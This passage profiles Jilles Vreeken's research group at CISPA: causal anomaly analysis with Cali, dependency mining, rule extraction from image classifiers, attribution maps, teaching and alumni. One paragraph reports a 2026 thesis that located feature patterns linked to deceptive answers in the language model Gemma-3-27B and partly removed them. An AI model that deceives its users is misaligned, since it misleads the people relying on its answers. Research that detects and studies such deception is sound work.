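Kaltenpoth defended his thesis, *Don't Confound Yourself*, summa cum laude in November 2024. It won the Helmholtz AI Dissertation Award for 2024 and the Dr. Eduard Martin Dissertation Award in 2025, according to CISPA (2026). He has continued the work with Praharsh Nanavati, a doctoral student in the group. Their method StruBi, accepted for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2026, uses data from several environments to distinguish hidden confounding from selection bias. Both problems make mechanisms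 appear to change together across environments.

### Cali: faulty measurements and changed mechanisms

Even without selection bias, individual records can be wrong. An odd pressure reading in a factory may come from a broken sensor or from a real change in the process, and the two need different repairs. In *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026) present Cali, a method for telling them apart. They posted the first version in January as *Causal Characterization of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*. This paper, too, is due to appear at NeurIPS.

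Cali treats each variable as having a true value and a recorded one. A faulty measurement changes only the recorded value, whereas a change in the mechanism alters the true value and so affects the variables downstream. Suppose X causes Y and Y causes Z, and one record has an unusually low Y. If Z is low to match, the mechanism behind Y probably changed. If Z is as expected from X, a measurement error in Y is more likely, because otherwise two mechanisms would have had to fail at once.

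The algorithm needs a causal graph, which a user can supply or another program can learn from the data. It then works as follows:

1. Fit each variable as a function of its direct causes, using a method that outliers don't easily distort.
2. Start by treating every value as normal.
3. Look for values that fit their causes or effects badly, and consider marking each as a faulty measurement or a changed mechanism.
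4. Accept a mark only if it improves the fit by more than it costs. Marks are cheaper for variables that already have many.

The penalty in step 4 works like a description length. In 2,000 records with five marks of one type on a variable, a sixth mark adds about 8 bits, plus the bits for the unusual value itself.

Suhr and colleagues tested how many of the true root causes Cali ranked at the top of its list. On data from a laboratory device with a known causal graph, Cali found about 90% of them when the anomalies were of medium strength (87% in one of the paper's tables). Only one other method reached that level, and only with strong anomalies. On protein measurements with weak anomalies, every method did poorly, although Cali usually got the type right for the causes it found.

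Those figures depend on giving Cali the correct graph. It did worse with a graph learned from the laboratory data, and a method that ignores causal structure overtook it when anomalies were strong. Only 11% to 14% of the links in the learned graphs were correct. Cleaning the data first made little difference, so the main weakness is in causal discovery itself.

Suhr and colleagues also ran Cali on 5,000 New York taxi trips. These are four of the six anomalies they present.

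| Distance (miles) | Time (minutes) | Fare | Cali's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.40 | 0.20 | $2.50 | Wrong distance |
| 3.90 | 94.65 | $10.00 | Wrong time |
| 1.80 | 8.48 | $52.00 | Different fare mechanism |
| 0.00 | 0.75 | $220.00 | Different fare mechanism |

The first taxi would have travelled at more than three times the speed of sound. The $52 trip had the flat fare for Kennedy airport, which doesn't depend on distance or time, so a different mechanism did set its price. The $220 trip may have been fraud. Suhr and colleagues chose these examples from Cali's highest-confidence cases, so the examples don't show how often it is right.

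If a variable has no effects in the graph, a faulty measurement can't be told apart from a changed mechanism, even with more data, because there is nothing downstream to check against.

### Two awards in 2018

Mandros, Boley and Vreeken won the best paper award at the 2018 IEEE International Conference on Data Mining for *Discovering Reliable Dependencies from Data*, according to Vreeken's publication list. In a small dataset, almost anything can seem to determine anything else. If every customer has a different combination of age, postcode and job, that combination "predicts" each customer's favourite jam perfectly, even if the preferences are random. A reliable measure has to allow for the dependence that would appear by chance. The paper examines how hard it is to search for dependencies under such a measure and presents better algorithms for doing so. Marx and Vreeken had used an earlier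 method by the same three researchers to select the ten features in their semiconductor study.

Vreeken also received the Tao Li Award at that conference, held in Singapore. The award is for researchers who finished their doctorate less than ten years earlier and have since done outstanding work in data mining, machine learning or AI. Saarland Informatics Campus' *Jilles Vreeken wins prestigious junior research award for data mining* describes it as the most prestigious award for young researchers in those fields. By then he was leading the EDA group at CISPA.

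## CISPA since 2018: explaining models, teaching and present role

At CISPA, Vreeken's group began to mine patterns in neural networks as well as in data. A neural network that classifies images passes each picture through layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron turns the numbers it receives from the previous layer into one number, its activation. The last layer has one neuron for each label the network can give, such as "pug". A picture produces thousands of activations, and most of them mean little on their own.

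In *What's in the Box?*, Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken (2021) looked for groups of neurons that are active together. They treated each picture like a shop receipt, with the neurons active on it as the items. A neuron counts as active if its activation is above zero. This ignores how strongly the neuron responds, but it let them use pattern mining methods.

### Rules between neurons

A rule X → Y means that the neurons in Y are usually active when the neurons in X are, where X and Y belong to different layers. In the first round, X is a set of labels and Y is a set of neurons in the layer just before the output.

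Real activations are noisy, so each rule also specifies how many members of X must be active for it to apply, and how many members of Y must be active for it to hold. Requiring all of X works like an "and", while requiring only one member works like an "or". The "or" is necessary for labels because each picture has only one label.

MDL is the criterion for choosing which rules to keep. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pictures show huskies and another 50 show malamutes, a similar breed. One neuron is active on 90 of these dog pictures and on 10 others.

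| | Without a rule (bits) | With {husky, malamute} → neuron (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Which 100 of the 1,000 pictures | 464 | – |
| Which 90 of the 100 dog pictures | – | 44 |
| Which 10 other pictures | – | 78 |
| The rule itself | – | about 50 |
| Total | 464 | about 172 |

Assuming a layer of 4,000 neurons that are each active on 100 pictures, the rule saves about 290 bits, so it is worth keeping. If a second neuron is active on the same pictures, adding it to this rule takes fewer bits than writing a separate one, because the description then lists the 90 dog pictures only once. The score therefore improves when neurons that are active together are grouped in one rule.

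Two layers with m and n neurons allow 2^(m+n) possible rules, far too many to check. The search algorithm, ExplaiNN, works as follows:

1. For each neuron in one layer, list the neurons or labels in the other layer that most reliably accompany it.
2. Try the first entry on the list as X, then the first two, and so on, with every setting for how many must be active. Keep the rule that saves the most bits.
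3. Merge rules whose left-hand sides are the same or nearly the same, as long as the total length falls.

Like Krimp and Slim, it is greedy and may miss the best set.

### Rules in an image classifier

Fischer and colleagues ran ExplaiNN on VGG-S, a network trained on labelled photographs from ImageNet. ExplaiNN took up to six hours and returned between a few hundred and 3,000 rules, depending on the network and the layers. That is a lot to read, but older rule miners typically return millions.

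One rule linked seven dog breeds, including the pug, the Pekinese and the Shih-Tzu, to five neurons. To see what such neurons respond to, researchers generate a "prototype", an artificial image that activates them strongly. The prototype for all five together showed the flat face these breeds share, while those for single neurons showed little that was recognisable. Other rules separated similar classes. Prototypes for the neurons linked only to huskies had sharper heads, and those for the neurons linked only to malamutes had fluffier fur.

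Fischer and colleagues traced classes back through several layers by using the neurons on the right side of one rule as the left side of the next. For totem poles, this led to groups of neurons for vertical structures and for the carved top of the pole. For a group of dog breeds, it led to side views of animals, which are common among the training photographs. They read this as a sign of overfitting, since dogs can also be seen from the front.

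These readings depend on a person's judgement of what a prototype shows. Fischer and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment in which they cut, for each class, the connections from the neurons that the rules linked to that class. Accuracy fell much further than when they cut the same number of connections at random, and for most classes it fell to zero. The network then often mistook the class for a closely related one, such as a palace for a monastery. The neurons in the rules matter for classification. But random connections are an easy baseline to beat, so the experiment doesn't show that choosing neurons in groups works better than choosing the strongest ones individually.

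They also compared VGG-S with a version fine-tuned (trained further) to recognise 102 kinds of flower. The same neurons produced nearly the same shapes in both networks, though with stronger colours after fine-tuning. Some prototypes for flowers still contained eyes or beaks. Fischer and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly rerouted existing features and created few new ones.

### Sharper attribution maps

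Rules describe how a network handles whole classes of pictures. To explain why it called one particular picture a cougar, people often use an attribution map, which scores each pixel by its contribution to the label. These maps tend to highlight irrelevant areas too. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025) argue that a main cause is the habit of computing the map from the raw score of a single label. The network chooses between labels, so the useful pixels are those that favour one label over the others. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

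Their first version, *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps*, sets out the method in three steps:

1. Compute an ordinary attribution map for each of several labels.
2. At each pixel, convert the labels' scores into shares that add up to 1, using a formula (softmax) that exaggerates differences.
3. Keep the pixel for a label only if the label's share is clearly above an equal share, and multiply its score by that share.

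Take three pixels and four labels, with scores between 0 and 1. An ordinary map for "cougar" would treat all three pixels alike.

| Pixel | Cougar | Lynx | Zebra | Bison | Cougar's share | New score for cougar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 25% | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% | 0.40 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 95% | 0.76 |

Pixel A supports every label equally, so it is left out. Pixel B is kept for both the cougar and the lynx, which would not happen if the lynx's map were subtracted from the cougar's. Pixel C is specific to the cougar. In one example on the project page, removing only the cougar's ear greatly lowered the network's confidence in its answer.

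The main test used 12,500 grids of four random photographs and measured how much of a map's total score fell in the correct quarter. With ResNet50, a standard image network, the share rose from 35% to 89% for one popular method and by 24 percentage points on average across five methods. However, Walter and colleagues gave their method the labels of all four photographs, and the test rewards maps that distinguish between those four.

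Other tests showed smaller gains. Scores rose by an average of four points on photographs of everyday scenes, and by 12 points on the grids with a vision transformer, a newer kind of network. Another test reveals the highest-scoring parts of a picture first and measures how quickly the network recognises it. Scores on this test improved by only 0.01 or 0.02 on ResNet50, and on the transformer they fell for three methods, by up to 0.08. The later version reports improvements of up to a factor of two, across 18 attribution methods and seven kinds of network. The approach needs little computation and works with existing tools, but the first version's results suggest that the benefit depends heavily on the network and on which labels one compares.

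### Patterns in a language model

In 2021, Fischer and colleagues left two problems for later: handling entire networks at once, and explaining networks based on attention, the design behind language models. To work at that scale, the group increasingly trains a neural network to find patterns instead of testing candidates one by one. Its method RuleNaps pairs its hidden neurons, with one for each side of a rule. RuleNaps can handle hundreds of thousands of items, according to the group's news page, CISPA's *Exploratory Data Analysis*.

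Two student theses from 2026 addressed the problems from 2021. Ghada Nait Said's master's thesis extracted human-recognisable concepts from each layer of an image network, then linked the layers with rules. In the resulting map, textures such as stripes combine into parts of objects and eventually into a tiger.

In her bachelor's thesis, which the group announced in August, Teodora Kamova looked for the causes of failures in Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight language model from Google. Her method, RegresNaps, searches the features of a sparse autoencoder for combinations that go with a numerical outcome, such as how little probability the model gives to the correct answer. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active features out of a very long list, and single features are often easier to interpret than single neurons. Kamova found interpretable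 patterns for errors in recalling facts, for distraction and for deception.

Kamova removed the patterns that accompany deception to test whether they cause it. The model then gave the truthful answer in up to 55% of the cases where it had been deceptive, which is good evidence that some of the patterns are causal. But even in the best result, removal failed in 45% of cases, and a practical remedy would also have to leave the model's other answers intact. Kamova, Walter and Joscha Cüppers had a related paper accepted for a spotlight presentation at a NeurIPS workshop in 2026.

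The group also builds interpretable models, which a person can read directly without a separate explanation. Its 2025 method NeuRules learns a list of if-then rules to try in order, such as "if the temperature is above 38 and the patient coughs, then flu". It learns the thresholds, combinations and order of the rules together. CISPA reports that the lists are smaller and better than those of earlier methods. Rule lists suit tables of measurements, but a short list of rules cannot replace a 27-billion-parameter language model, so the group still needs methods for explaining existing models.

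### Teaching

Vreeken has taught Topics in Algorithmic Data Analysis at Saarland University every summer since 2014, at first with Pauli Miettinen. He describes it as a course on hot topics "that the lecturer thinks are cool", so its schedule is a fair guide to his interests. The sessions below are from CISPA's *Topics in Algorithmic Data Analysis SS'19* (2019) and *Topics in Algorithmic Data Analysis 2026* (2026), leaving out introductions, wrap-ups and a "surprise" in 2026.

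| Subject | Sessions in 2019 | Sessions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns and their significance | 4 | 3 |
| Dependence and causality | 3 | 3 |
| Graphs and tensors (tables with more than two dimensions) | 3 | 0 |
| Fairness | 1 | 0 |
| Explaining models and building interpretable ones | 0 | 2 |

The sessions on models replaced those on graphs and tensors more than those on patterns. The Krimp paper, required reading in 2019, was optional in 2026. That year the required reading on interpretability was the NeuRules paper, and *What's in the Box?* and *Hidden in Plain Sight* were optional.

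Students write four reports on research papers and take an oral exam. The reports must contain original criticism, not just summaries. In 2026 students were also not allowed to use language models to write any part of a report, because the course is meant to develop their own critical reading and thinking. If a report leaves doubt about whether the student understood the topic, the student has to discuss it in person and can fail.

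From winter 2020 to winter 2023, Vreeken also taught Elements of Machine Learning, twice with Isabel Valera and then with Aleksandar Bojchevski and Krikamol Muandet. This broader course covers how to choose a method for a dataset, set its parameters and judge the resulting model. In 2017 and 2019 he gave a non-credit talk called "Don't Panic – or – How to Survive a PhD".

Vreeken has twice won the Busy Beaver Award, a teaching prize at Saarland University. The first was for the 2015 edition of Topics in Algorithmic Data Analysis, which students rated 1.25 on a scale where 1 is best, according to CISPA. In October 2025, the computer science students' council gave him and David Kaltenpoth the award for a seminar on information-theoretic machine learning they had taught the previous winter. In its announcement, the group gave all the credit to the eight participants.

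### Doctoral students and former members

Seven members of the group have completed doctorates since late 2022, according to the group's news and CISPA's *Group Members*.

| Defence | Name | Thesis |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Janis Kalofolias | *Subgroup Discovery for Structure Targets* |
| November 2023 | Sebastian Dalleiger | *Characteristics and Commonalities* |
| July 2024 | Boris Wiegand | *Understanding, Predicting, Optimizing Business Processes using Data* |
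| November 2024 | David Kaltenpoth | *Don't Confound Yourself* |
| February 2025 | Osman Mian | *Practically Applicable Causal Discovery* |
| September 2025 | Joscha Cüppers | *Discovering Actionable Insights from Event Sequences* |
| July 2026 | Sarah Mameche | *Causal Learning under Distribution Shifts using Independent Change of Mechanisms* |

Three of the seven theses are about causality. Matthijs van Leeuwen, who was a fellow student of Vreeken's in Utrecht and is now in Leiden, sat on the committee for Cüppers's thesis.

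Kaltenpoth and Cüppers stayed on as postdocs. Four of the ten former doctoral students and postdocs on CISPA's alumni list now have the title of professor: Mario Boley, Dalleiger, Michael Kamp and Alexander Marx. Fischer was working at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in March 2025 and still publishes with the group.

Since Mameche's defence, the group has had seven doctoral students. Four of them, Jawad Al Rahwanji, Nait Said, Luis Paulus and Hendrik Suhr, had written their master's theses there, and Sascha Xu had been a student research assistant. Vreeken evidently recruits many of his researchers from the students he has taught or supervised.

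### Present role and public views

Vreeken holds a W3 professorship at CISPA, the highest professorial grade in Germany. He is also an honorary professor of computer science at Saarland University. In 2024 he became a Fellow of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, which lists his areas as causality, interpretability and fairness. He and Wei Ding of the University of Massachusetts Boston chaired the program committee of the 2025 IEEE International Conference on Data Mining (IEEE ICDM, 2025). He has published more than 130 conference and journal papers, according to CISPA.

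His public statements are mostly about method. He says on his CISPA page that he wants to avoid unjustified assumptions about data and models, and that he often uses information theory to identify what is worth knowing, then develops fast algorithms to extract it in a form people can interpret. He was also a guest on a podcast from the Leibniz Institute for New Materials, in an episode about what AI needs for scientific discovery. The episode covered COVID-detection models that failed in practice and the correlation between shark attacks and ice cream sales, which is usually explained by hot weather. He doesn't discuss AI risk or regulation on his CISPA page, and the Helmholtz profile of him doesn't mention them.

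In that profile, the Helmholtz Association itself makes a stronger claim, that even highly powerful models generally can't distinguish correlation from causation or infer causal relationships. It offers no evidence, and whether the claim is true depends on what information the model has.

Both models and human analysts need further assumptions to tell cause from effect in a table of past records. Vreeken's group tries to supply suitable ones. TabOrder, one of its 2026 methods, learns a causal order for the columns of a table and predicts each column only from its causes, so that its predictions remain more accurate when someone intervenes.

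Helmholtz's claim is too broad when applied to language models. They learn from text, including reports of experiments, so they can correctly answer that sunlight makes a solar cell produce electricity, and not the reverse, without inferring it from measurements. A language model working as an agent can also run an experiment or a causal-discovery program, and its conclusion then depends on the same assumptions as a person's would. But recalling a known cause is much easier than discovering a new one, so correct answers to familiar questions are weak evidence that a model can do the work Vreeken's methods are for.
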